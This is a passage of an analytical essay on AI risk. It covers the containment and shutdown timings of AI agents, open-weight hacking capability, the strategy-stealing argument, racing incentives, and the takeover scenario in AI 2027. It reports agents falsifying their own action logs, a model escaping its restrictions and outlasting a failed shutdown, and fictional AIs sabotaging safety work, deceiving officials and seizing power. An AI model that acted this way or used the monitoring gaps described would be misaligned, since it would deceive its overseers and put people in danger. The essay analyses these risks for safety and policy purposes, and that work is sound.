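The agents' poor concealment is also weaker evidence than it seems. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts contained small successful falsifications. OpenAI found no attempt that altered the logs its graders or monitors read, so the two accounts may concern different records. Either way, the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and had hardly tried to fool people, though they may have been no better at that.

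Kapoor and Narayanan have the better case on the cause of the July attack, since OpenAI's own tests support them. Their optimism about later attacks is less secure because it depends on companies adopting the right controls. They admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and underestimated how fast AI could improve at hacking. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree, calling the control of AI agents an unsolved problem that needs more research.

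The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Kapoor and Narayanan grant that better agents may shift the balance in computer security toward attackers, and they want urgent action to prevent it. They expect work on controlling agents to help more than work on alignment, and they want companies to be liable for what their agents do. Amodei proposes a three-step plan for developers to slow down so that safety work can catch up. If control methods improve as fast as the agents do, the botnet he describes is unlikely to come from a developer that uses them, but it could still come from one that doesn't.

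### Thirty-five seconds

OpenAI slowed its work twice after the attack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, attributes the first slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the company's "critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and extended its monitoring. It also told staff who received the most severe alerts to pause the flagged activity unless they could confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

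The second slowdown came after an internal research model got around its restrictions on September 20 and contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. TechSpot reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models and planned to resume only after checking its fixes and making further attempts to defeat its own protections.

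Since July, detection time had fallen from days to minutes, but stopping the model had become the slower step. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for research, internal use and public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the main changes for research are that training now takes place without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. When staff order a halt, the system stops the model's output within 35 seconds.

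The 35-second shutdown starts only when somebody gives the order. If an alert took 15 minutes, a person took three minutes to respond and the staff used their full 30 minutes to decide, the model would have 48 minutes before the shutdown began. In July the agents sent about ten messages a minute on average, so they could have exchanged nearly 500 in 48 minutes and about six more during the shutdown. An automatic stop avoids the human delay if the monitors detect the problem and the mechanism works, but the mechanism failed in September.

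This is a large improvement for OpenAI, which needed nine days in July to find every version of the model. But the halt system can stop only jobs that run on machines OpenAI controls. It could not stop a stolen copy of the model running elsewhere, or a similar model that someone else had built and chosen to run without a way to stop it.

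## Open-weight models that anyone can run without restrictions

OpenAI took nine days in July to find every version of a model that ran only on its own machines. Nobody could find every copy of an open-weight model, because people download copies, alter them and run them wherever they like. Each release of a capable open-weight model leads to an unknown number of unrestricted deployments, so these are already common. None has caused a catastrophe. Either these models can't easily cause one or few people have tried, and neither explanation gives much reason to expect more capable models to be safe.

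The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, the most capable open-weight model of late 2026, on October 23 and published its parameters, or weights, on November 4. Its nearly three trillion weights take up about three terabytes at one byte each, so a criminal would have to rent or buy data-center hardware to run it. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, got out of a test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online, much as OpenAI's agents tried to cheat on their test. When someone runs such a model privately, there may be no monitoring of what it does.

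### What Moonshot's filter removed

Moonshot left material about cyberattacks out of K3.1 Pro's training so that the release would not make freely available models better at hacking. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of the company's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
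| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The filter doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. This matters most for attacks with many steps. If an attack requires the model to succeed at ten such tasks in a row, and the outcomes are independent, the filter cuts the attack's chance of working from 37% to 12%, though an attacker can often try again.

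But the released model kept 83% of the improvement over K3, and an attacker can instead use DeepSeek's model, which scored higher on the test. Moonshot's restraint therefore lowered the best score available to an attacker by about 5 points, from 90.5% to DeepSeek's 85.7%. More filtering by Moonshot alone would not have lowered it further.

Filtering is still harder to undo than the usual safeguard, training a model to refuse dangerous requests. A model that refuses still has the knowledge, and a fairly small amount of further training can often make it answer. If the model never had the knowledge, whoever retrains it has to supply that knowledge, along with computing power and some skill. That stops casual users, but a well-funded group could do it and then share the altered weights with everyone else.

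Filtering also cannot remove a skill that a model can work out from what else it knows. Exploiting a software flaw largely takes programming and patience, and Moonshot wanted K3.1 Pro to be good at both. Users can also supply missing information in their requests, and K3.1 Pro accepts up to a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of K3 with much more training, so leaving material out of that later training would not have erased what K3 had already learned.

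### How far open models trail

Researchers usually measure the lag by counting the days from when a closed model, which people can use only through its developer, first reached a score to when the weights of an open model with the same score became public. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies this method to an index that combines many tests of general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. No better open model had appeared by December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

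Another method compares the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the best closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones can. The closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months, so they were at the open models' level about

5.5 × log<sub>2</sub>(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

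earlier. Mozilla also estimates that open models' task length doubles every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in less than a year.

Such extrapolations have a poor record. In June, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend on one popular index and found that the gap would close on that date. Dborin warned that this was probably misleading, since the average gap across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed at just under five months. On 3 December, the best open model was still three months behind by Raschka's measure. One difficulty, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), is that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so a fixed set cannot fairly compare models across several years.

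The lag seems to be longer for hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the open models of mid-2026 four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The best of them, GLM-5.2, matched closed models four months older than itself on the short tasks. On the networks, where an attack has dozens of steps, it matched only a model nearly seven months older.

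Kimi K3 came out soon afterwards. The institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it on a simulated network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not prevent the attempts. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company would be harder to attack. But K3.1 Pro scores more than twice as high as K3 on Moonshot's hacking test, so people can now download a model considerably better at hacking than K3.

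The lag is roughly three to seven months, and more likely to be in the upper half of that range for long, complicated attacks. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. That head start gives defenders extra time only if the laboratories let them use those models, as Anthropic did for some organizations with Mythos Preview, or at least warn them what is coming.

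### Cheaper training

Pilz, Heim and Brown, who wrote *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a model of why there is a lag at all. A developer spends an amount *i* on computing power for training. Better chips turn each dollar into more computing operations, and better algorithms turn each operation into more performance, so performance is

*p* = *f*<sub>a</sub>(*f*<sub>h</sub>(*i*)),

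where *f*<sub>h</sub> stands for the hardware and *f*<sub>a</sub> for the algorithms. Both improve over time. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys better performance, so the largest investors move on to something new as smaller ones arrive where they used to be.

The access effect can be very fast. Pilz and his co-authors report that the price of AI hardware performance halved about every two years, while the computing needed to reach a fixed level of image recognition halved every nine months. Together, these trends halve the cost of reaching that level about every six and a half months, a factor of about 160 over four years. This roughly fits their example of an image classifier that cost more than $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

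If a dangerous ability first cost $100 million to train and that cost fell at that rate, a group with $1 million could afford it after about three and a half years, and a person with $10,000 after about seven. The largest investors would have those years to study the danger and prepare for it with their better models.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, a group with $1 million no longer has to wait until it can afford to train such a model. It only has to pay to run it, which may cost very little. AISI estimates that a long attempt to attack one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, compared with $46 and $1.19 with the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, respectively. Stealing a closed developer's weights would also remove the wait.

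Even without published or stolen weights, the largest investors' lead does not always protect people. In a field that strongly favors attack, as biology may, they could have the better model and still be unable to stop someone with a worse one. Their lead can also shrink once models do a task almost perfectly, because more spending then hardly improves performance, while the access effect continues to bring others up to the same level. Even then, the largest investors could still run more copies for defense.

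Some dangerous abilities might also appear first in a specialized model from a small developer, outside the few large companies that governments watch most closely. Specialized models can need far less computing than general ones. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about a thousandth of the computing that the language model GPT-3 did. Developers also sometimes discover what a model can do only after many people have it, and by then the lead has passed without anyone using it.

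### The adaptation buffer

In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the time between a capability's first appearance in the most advanced models and its wide availability an *adaptation buffer*. During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

Toner accepts much of the weakest-link view, including that enough people want to do harm and that a single attack could be catastrophic. She disagrees that governments must permanently keep dangerous AI from spreading. Regulators can keep track of the most advanced models because only a few developers can afford to train them. But helping a novice attack a power grid takes a fixed level of performance, and the cost of reaching that level keeps falling. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb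 needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch everyone with a large plot of land. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that real nuclear controls have been enormously costly, and have worked as well as they have because weapons need enriched uranium.

The length of the buffer matters only in relation to how long the defense takes. If open models lag by *L* months, and a defense takes *B* months to build and *I* months to install everywhere, the world is exposed for

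*B* + *I* − *L*

months, or not at all if the result is zero or less. With a lag of 6 months, 2 months to build and 9 to install, that is 5 months.

| Change to the example | Lag | Build | Install | Months exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 2 | 9 | 5 |
| Open models trail by only 3 months | 3 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Open models trail by 10 months | 10 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| AI builds the defense almost at once | 6 | 0 | 9 | 3 |
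| The defense is twice as hard to build | 6 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Automatic updates install it in a month | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Installation takes two years | 6 | 2 | 24 | 20 |

Two months is a realistic time to build a software defense, since the PHP maintainers took about ten weeks. Even if AI cut this to zero, three months of exposure would remain in the example, because installation accounts for most of the delay. Hospitals and water companies can take years to replace old equipment, and nobody could provide clean air in most buildings within nine months.

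These figures treat the world as wholly exposed until the last machine has the defense. If people install it at a steady rate and attackers get the capability after a lag of six months, 56% of machines lack the defense at that point, and the share falls to zero over the next five months. That is equivalent to 1.4 months of full exposure. With a lag of three months, 89% of machines lack the defense when attackers get the capability, and the last machine gets it eight months later, which is equivalent to 3.6 months of full exposure. Halving the lag therefore makes the total exposure about two and a half times as large. Defenders can reduce this exposure by protecting the most important machines first.

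Capabilities also arrive one after another. If a new one appears every four months and each exposes the world for five months, the defense against at least one attack is always incomplete. Preparing separately for each would then never be enough, and people would need defenses that work against many attacks, such as faster patching. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues for this general capacity to adapt, which it calls resilience.

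Toner suggests that developers lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of open models, and that researchers forecast dangerous capabilities so that work on defenses starts earlier. In the example, starting that work five months before the capability appears would remove the exposure. A five-month delay in release would do the same, but only if every open-weight developer with a comparable model took part. Moonshot sells access to a model before it publishes the weights, which at least allows others to test it beforehand. The British and American institutes published their results on K3 four days before its weights were due.

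Toner does not promise that adaptation will work. She is pessimistic about humanity's chances if AI advances so fast that several new dangers arrive within a few years. She also doesn't expect adaptation to help as much against AI systems that seek power themselves, because people have long experience with the misuse of dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than they are.

### What a hosting company can see

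A company that runs a model on its own servers can read what users ask for, close their accounts and warn their victims. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort them. In November it described an espionage campaign against about 30 targets, which it blamed on a group backed by the Chinese state. Anthropic closed the attackers' accounts in both cases. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) notes that only Anthropic's own monitoring revealed the espionage campaign, and that outside researchers disputed the account because Anthropic published no technical traces they could check.

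Companies that host models also miss some misuse. From late December 2025 to mid-February 2026, someone used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to help break into nine Mexican government agencies. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government…* attributes the attack to a small group, while Check Point Research attributes it to a single operator. The campaign involved 1,088 requests, which led to 5,317 commands. Each request gave a hosting company a chance to notice the attack, but it continued for about seven weeks.

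When attackers run a private copy of a model, no company can see what they do with it. The public then learns about an attack only if the victim detects and discloses it, or if the attacker is careless. The details of a theft from Taiwan's government in July 2026 became known because the attackers were careless. The security company Dream found an archive of about 1,400 of their working files, according to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government*. Over about four days, up to eight AI agents at a time had mapped 21 connected systems, broken into 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records.

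*Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports, based on Dream's research, that the agents also got into a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* adds that Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the attack on August 13 without publicly blaming any state.

News reports often call the theft an attack with open-source AI, a term that here refers to Hermes and OpenClaw, the programs that directed the agents. Such programs can use either a hosted or a downloaded model, so the theft alone does not show how dangerous open-weight models are. The same caution applies to a case described in *Open-Source AI Agents Breach 27 Companies, Steal 600,000 Credit Card Records* (Ahmed, 2026). Both crimes were serious, but human hackers have often reached the same scale.

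When attackers run a model privately, no hosting company can stop them, but other defenses remain. Suppose hosting companies stop half of the attacks that use their models, and victims' own defenses stop 90% of the attacks that reach them. Then 5% of attacks with hosted models succeed, compared with 10% of attacks with private ones. The private model is a few months behind, but for most crimes the higher success rate probably outweighs that disadvantage.

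Many people use open models through companies that host them rather than running them privately. Cloutier and colleagues report that one such company, Fireworks, handles more than 40 trillion tokens a day, about twice the volume of OpenAI's service for software developers in March. These companies could watch for misuse, as Anthropic does. That would catch careless criminals, but not those who run models on their own hardware.

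### Open models in defenders' hands

Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 during the July attack after leading commercial models refused to examine the evidence. Defenders can use an open-weight model without the developer's permission, just as criminals can ignore the developer's rules, and the developer cannot withdraw the model during an emergency. A hospital can run an open-weight model inside its own network and keep patients' data there. AISI warns that publishing weights creates a permanent risk of misuse, but it also uses open models for safety research that requires access to the weights.

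Open-weight models are also cheap. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models always solved, using the developers' advertised prices. In one comparison, a task cost $15.17 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. In the other, it cost $12.50 with Opus 4.5 and 28 cents with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though actual costs may vary with the company that runs the open model. At that price, a volunteer project that could never afford a large security team can have a model search all of its code for security flaws. Safeguards that weaken an open model's hacking skills, like Moonshot's filter, make it less useful for this work, because searching for a flaw takes much the same skill whether the goal is to fix it or exploit it.

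As with PHP, how much this helps depends on whether people install the patches. The owner of an old website who never installs them doesn't benefit from Kimi K3.1 Pro, but an attacker can use the model to find that website and thousands of others like it.

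## Whether restrained actors can outcompete an unrestricted AI

A criminal with an open-weight model can rob thousands of badly maintained websites without coming close to controlling the world's money, factories or armies. An AI system that wanted lasting power would have to take these from people who already hold nearly all of them and have their own AI. If those people can gain influence by the same methods as the AI, they may stay ahead of it without finding and stopping every dangerous system.

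In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes the most developed argument that restrained actors can outcompete an unrestricted AI. He imagines that misaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. He assumes that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has an analogous strategy that gains them about as much flexible influence, meaning influence they can decide later how to use. If the assumption holds, people should end up with about 99% of the influence over the future.

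### A proof about equal players

The name comes from an argument about board games. In noughts and crosses, both players have the same moves available and an extra mark never hurts, so the second player can't have a method that always wins. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then follow the same method, and both players would be certain to win.

Christiano relies on a theorem about games with many players that Jessica Taylor proves in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. The players divide a fixed total of 1 under rules that treat them all alike. If a coalition knows how the others will play and contains at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, for some whole number *k* above 1, it can secure an expected share of at least (*k* − 1)/*k*.

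Suppose there are 100 equal players, one of them a misaligned AI. If each of the other 99 adopts the AI's strategy without coordinating, all 100 expect an equal share of 1%, because the rules treat everyone alike. Nine of ten equal developers could secure 90% in the same way, but a coalition with slightly less than two thirds of the players can be sure of only half.

An expected share of 1% may mean that the AI gets 1% of everything, or that it has a 1% chance of getting everything. Christiano's conclusion is reassuring in the first case. In the second, one deployment has a 1% chance of ending human control, and more deployments may follow.

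The theorem also requires a fixed total, which a war or a pandemic would shrink. Taylor warns that the best way to gain resources depends on a player's circumstances, so people would have to adapt the AI's strategy to their own. Christiano thinks the assumption is a plausible default, but said in the comments that he meant it to be assumed for the sake of argument. Wei Dai, another commenter, suggested that people treat it as a goal and work to make it true.

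### Where copying fails

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail and considers the difficulty of alignment the most important. If every highly capable AI pursues goals its makers did not intend, people can't copy the strategy of building one and letting it act for them. The nine careful developers need systems that are capable and trustworthy.

Users might hold back even a trustworthy AI. Wei Dai pointed out that an AI that defers to people may repeat their mistakes, and that people may fail to understand the strategy they are supposed to copy. Christiano answered that instead of giving detailed orders, such as to start a car company, users could ask the AI to gain flexible influence and keep them in control of it. This works only if people trust an AI whose plans they can't fully follow. *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (Byrnes, 2022) lists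 a lack of such trust among the reasons good AI might fail to stop bad AI.

Several of Christiano's other exceptions matter less for a single unrestricted deployment.

| Possible failure | Christiano's reply |
|---|---|
| Later generations may have different values | He is mostly content to let them decide |
| Companies and governments may not serve the people they act for | No separate solution |
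| An AI may manipulate people into changing what they want | They could speak only in controlled settings, though many would hate to |
| Some values may spread by argument more easily than others | No full answer |
| AIs with simple, explicit goals may cooperate more easily than people do | People can share gains fairly, vote, or hold lotteries for control |
| Much of humanity's influence may run through simulated worlds | He sees no particular reason why copying would fail there |

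The remaining exceptions are more serious here. People need air, food and a tolerable climate, and a misaligned AI may not. It could threaten to release a plague or ruin the ecosystems people depend on, but people could not threaten it in the same way. Christiano replies that machines also have weaknesses, since they rely on complicated infrastructure. That is true, but people rely on much of the same infrastructure. Cutting off electricity to a city's data centers might stop the AI, but it might also stop the city's hospitals and water pumps.

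He also mentions the extreme option of storing people safely and reviving them after the danger has passed. He thinks this would almost certainly be unnecessary and that most people would be very unhappy if it were needed.

Destruction is often easier than protection, which favors whoever is willing to destroy. Defenders with 99% of the resources can afford to protect against an attacker with the other 1% as long as defense costs no more than 99 times as much as attack. For an engineered pathogen, the RAND researchers describe a defense that costs more than 1,000 times as much as the attack. Copying the attacker's methods may also do nothing to stop the attack.

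Copying an unrestricted AI's tactics also comes too late if it attacks by surprise and leaves nobody able to respond. The closest human equivalent of the AI's first strike would be to destroy the AI first, which people can't do if they don't know it exists.

An actor with little to lose can take risks that others can't. Suppose a plan has a 5% chance of giving whoever tries it control of everything and a 95% chance of destroying everything, including them. An AI that controls 1% and cares only about its expected share would raise that share to 5% by trying the plan, while people who control the other 99% would see theirs fall to 5% if they tried it. Otto and SammyDMartin similarly argue that an AI that wants to survive and expects its developer to shut it down may attempt a takeover while it is still weaker than its opponents, because even a small chance of success is better than certain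 defeat.

Christiano doubts that recklessness of this kind adds much to the danger, because it seems easier to kill everyone on purpose than by accident. But he says threats could be a big problem, because the majority could not copy a minority that threatened to destroy the world unless it received half of everything.

Restrained actors may therefore not be safe even if they hold most of the world's resources. An AI that controlled only 1 percent of world output would have lost the competition for influence by a wide margin. But it would still have more than $1 trillion a year, roughly what the United States spends on its armed forces, and could use it to cause a catastrophe.

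### What slower growth costs

Some losses from restraint occur only once. If the careful majority lost half its resources to a single round of safety work, it would still have 49.5 units to the AI's 1, or 98% of the total. Christiano's last exception is that people want things other than influence over the future, which he thinks may give misaligned AI a one-time advantage. If people put a tenth of their resources into gaining future influence and the AI puts in everything, the AI gets about 9% of the influence instead of 1%.

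But people who spend instead of investing may also grow more slowly every year, and that disadvantage compounds. Suppose restrained actors start with 99 times the resources of the unrestricted one and grow at a yearly rate *r*, while the unrestricted one grows at *u*. The two are equal after

ln(99) / ln((1 + *u*) / (1 + *r*))

years. With growth of 30% and 60%, that is about 22 years.

| Restrained actors | Unrestricted actor | Years to parity from 99% | Years to parity from 90% |
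|---|---|---|---|
| Grow 30% a year | Grows 35% a year | 122 | 58 |
| Grow 30% a year | Grows 45% a year | 42 | 20 |
| Grow 30% a year | Grows 60% a year | 22 | 11 |
| Double every 6 months | Doubles every 5 months | 17 | 8 |
| Double every 6 months | Doubles every 3 months | 3.3 | 1.6 |

The restrained actors' starting lead matters less than the difference in growth rates. If they start with a 90% share and grow 30% a year while the unrestricted actor grows 60%, starting with 99% instead would delay the unrestricted actor from catching up by about 11 years. Keeping the 90% start but cutting the unrestricted actor's growth to 35% would delay it by about 47 years.

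Most of the shift also happens late. At annual growth rates of 30% and 60%, the unrestricted actor has 7.5% of the total after ten years and 39% after twenty. In the fastest case in the table, its share grows from 10% to half in 19 months, so governments that waited for it to reach 10% before acting would have little time.

These figures assume that growth rates stay constant and that neither side does anything to the other. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers what happens if growth speeds up as an economy gets bigger. Once AI can do most work, output can pay for more AI workers and robots, which produce more output. In Forethought's simple model, an economy that starts at size *Y*<sub>0</sub> has size

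*Y*(*t*) = *Y*<sub>0</sub> / (1 − *k* *Y*<sub>0</sub> *t*)

at time *t*, and its growth rate at any moment is *k* times its current size. If *k* is the same for everyone, a bloc with 99% of output starts out growing 99 times as fast as one with 1%. The unrestricted actor would need a *k* more than 99 times as high to catch up. An actor that was only twice as efficient would fall further behind, the opposite of what happens under steady exponential growth.

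This favors restrained actors only if they trade with one another as a single economy and keep the unrestricted actor out. Forethought thinks that countries behind the leader could often keep up by copying its technology, and a small unrestricted actor could keep up with the majority in the same way. Stopping this would take a large, coordinated effort, because each company profits from selling to everyone, including the unrestricted actor.

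An embargo could still do a lot to hold back an unrestricted AI. No country makes advanced chips entirely by itself, and an AI with 1% of the world's resources would find it even harder to do so. A comment on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* suggests that even a small nation could outgrow everyone else with a long enough head start in self-improving AI, but only if others neither attacked it nor imposed a very strong embargo.

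Britain's share of world output grew about eightfold during the industrial revolution, according to Forethought. A similar increase would take a single AI project from 1% of world output to about 8%, leaving restrained actors with more than 90%.

### Whether restraint survives the race

All these calculations assume that most actors will stay restrained. A company that sees a rival pull ahead may loosen the limits on its own AI, and its competitors may then do the same.

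Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, models this as a contest between at least two players. Each chooses how loosely to restrict its technology, and a looser choice makes the technology stronger. Somewhere there is a threshold, the same for everyone but unknown, beyond which the technology causes a catastrophe. Only the loosest player's choice matters for this. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that looseness *x* reaches the threshold, player *i*'s expected payoff is

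[1 − *F*(*x*<sub>max</sub>)] × *s*<sub>i</sub> × π<sub>i</sub> − *F*(*x*<sub>max</sub>),

where *x*<sub>max</sub> is the loosest choice anyone makes, *s*<sub>i</sub> is the player's chance of winning the contest and π<sub>i</sub> is how much the player values winning. A catastrophe costs every player 1, and surviving without winning is worth 0.

Player i's chance of winning is *x*<sub>i</sub><sup>α</sup> divided by the sum of the same expression for all players, where *x*<sub>i</sub> is how loose player i is. The exponent α determines how much being looser improves a player's odds. If one of two players is 10% looser than the other, its odds of winning are 1.33 to 1 when α is 3 and about 17 to 1 when α is 30.

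A player that is stricter than another can loosen its limits to the other's level without adding risk, since the looser player already determines the risk. Loosening also improves its chance of winning, so it always does so. In any equilibrium where players don't choose at random, they therefore all choose the same level of restriction, even if some care much more about safety than others.

The player who most wants to win determines which common levels of restriction can last, because a level fails if that player would gain by loosening restrictions further. Having no restrictions is always an equilibrium, because no player can reduce the risk by being careful alone. If α is high enough, it is the only equilibrium, even if every player values victory far less than they fear catastrophe.

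In Polborn's numerical example, the risk of catastrophe rises in proportion to looseness, and the benefit of winning is a tenth as large as the harm from a catastrophe. His formula gives these risks for the safest equilibrium.

| Competitors | Risk when α = 3 | Risk when α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 42% |
| 5 | 4% | 32% |
| 10 | 3% | 21% |

With two competitors and α at 30, each has an expected payoff of about −0.39. If both accepted strict limits and had equal chances of winning, each could expect a payoff of almost 0.05. A single developer without rivals would take no risk.

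In Polborn's model, more competitors make the world safer, because a slightly stronger technology is less likely to beat nine rivals than one. But the players all have the same estimate of the risk, so the model leaves out the unilateralist's curse, in which more developers make it more likely that one of them underestimates the risk and goes ahead. In reality, an eleventh developer could well add more risk through this kind of error than it removes by weakening the incentive to race.

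The model is a strict version of the weakest-link view, in which the most reckless player alone determines the risk. Careful players then have no selfish reason to remain careful, so the nine restrained developers may not stay restrained for long. The model assumes that nobody can detect a dangerous system, contain it, or use a safe one for defense, so it can't show that these measures would fail.

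### Penalties for unsafe products

Players in Polborn's main model can loosen their restrictions for free, but he also considers a version in which raising their level of dangerous activity costs them money. Players who care much less about winning may then hold back while others go further. If the cost rises steeply enough, the race no longer has to end in complete recklessness.

Customers and courts can impose such costs. In October 2023, a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors company, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, partly because the company had not been open about the dragging. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide, and its chief executive resigned. General Motors gave up on the business in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion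 on it. The accident cost Cruise far more than it could have gained from a few months' lead, while its rival Waymo kept its permits and expanded.

A penalty deters a company only if the expected loss exceeds the gain. If a developer would earn $2 billion by dropping a safeguard and has a 20% chance of getting caught, the penalty has to be more than $10 billion to deter it.

Liability works less well for the largest harms. A company worth $100 billion can't pay for $1 trillion of damage, so its owners may ignore nine tenths of the harm they risk. After a catastrophe, there may also be no court to sue them in. Lawmakers could require insurance or punish dangerous conduct before it causes harm. But Cruise's failure was easy to see, whereas a misaligned AI that behaved well until it was powerful would please its customers for years. Its developer might face no penalties until it was too late,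 and a criminal group or a foreign army might never face any.

Racing may also benefit a company much more than the public. A developer can earn a fortune by being six months ahead, while most people just get the same technology six months sooner. A short delay could therefore lose the developer a lot of money but do little harm to the public, especially if governments use the time to prepare. Only a rule that binds all the main competitors would let each of them slow down without falling behind.

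### Offering a better product

A commenter on *AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, a 2023 forum post, proposed that restrained actors could also compete by giving people a safer system that they prefer. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

The post argues that many people would reasonably see deploying AGI as hostile, even if the AGI did exactly what its creator wanted. The creator would be risking other people's lives and could impose its values on them. States that felt threatened might bomb data centers to prevent this.

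The commenter replied that, setting alignment aside, Google could build an AGI that served only Google, but someone else could sell one that did what customers wanted, and customers would buy that one. The commenter argued that making sure someone builds the good product would be more reliable than trying to prevent anyone from building the bad one.

If a company wants to dominate a market, restrained actors can compete by making better offers to the customers, workers and suppliers it needs. Competition is a much weaker defense against a misaligned AI that steals what it needs, since the AI can break into people's computers whether or not they buy it. It could keep running even if a competing product won 99% of the market.

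The post's author replied that the argument assumed an AI powerful enough to conquer the world quickly, and agreed that a slower transition might be less dramatic. Even then, the author worried that an army of AIs that always obeyed would give a few people enormous power, because their orders would not be limited by the risk of mutiny, as they are with human soldiers.

Another participant doubted that competition could keep the peace for long. Such competition would require many AI systems of roughly equal ability. Individuals or small groups might be able to build AGI within ten years of the first states and large companies doing so, and someone would eventually build a misaligned one by mistake.

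The discussion also covered police forces and armies, which would need to rely on good AI to keep up with criminals and hostile states that used AI. One participant concluded that nobody should develop AI at all if it was too unreliable for that work or made a coup too easy.

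## Whether a self-improving AI could pull ahead of every defender

Competition between AI systems protects people only while the systems are roughly equal. They might not stay equal if one company's AI took over AI research, because each improvement would help it find the next one sooner. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed story about such a system, with two endings. In one, an AI kills almost everyone in 2030, and in the other, the leading company slows down and people keep control.

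### From automated research to a takeover

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In early 2026, AI speeds up OpenBrain's work on algorithms by 50%. By June 2027, the company makes a year of algorithmic progress every month. In September, 300,000 copies of a new system, Agent-4, make a year of progress every week.

Agent-4 does not share the goals OpenBrain tried to give it. Its training rewarded success at tasks, but rewarded honesty mainly where someone could check. Researchers find signs that it is sabotaging safety work, and a whistleblower tells the press. A committee of managers and officials then votes 6 to 4 to keep using it, partly because DeepCent is only two months behind. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4.

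| Date in the story | Step | What the step needs |
|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | Agent-4 outwits the weaker AI that monitors it | A large lead over its overseers |
| Until October 2027 | The public and allied governments don't know how capable the best systems are | Secrecy |
| November–December 2027 | Agent-5 hides its aims and wins the trust of senior officials | Secrecy and a large lead over its overseers |
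| 2028 | DeepCent's AI realizes what Agent-5 is doing and makes a deal with it | Secrecy, but no large lead over the rival |
| 2029 | Both countries adopt a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, which secretly serves the two AIs' goals | Secrecy |
| 2030 | Consensus-1 releases a dozen diseases and sends drones after the survivors | An attack without warning, and control of the factories |

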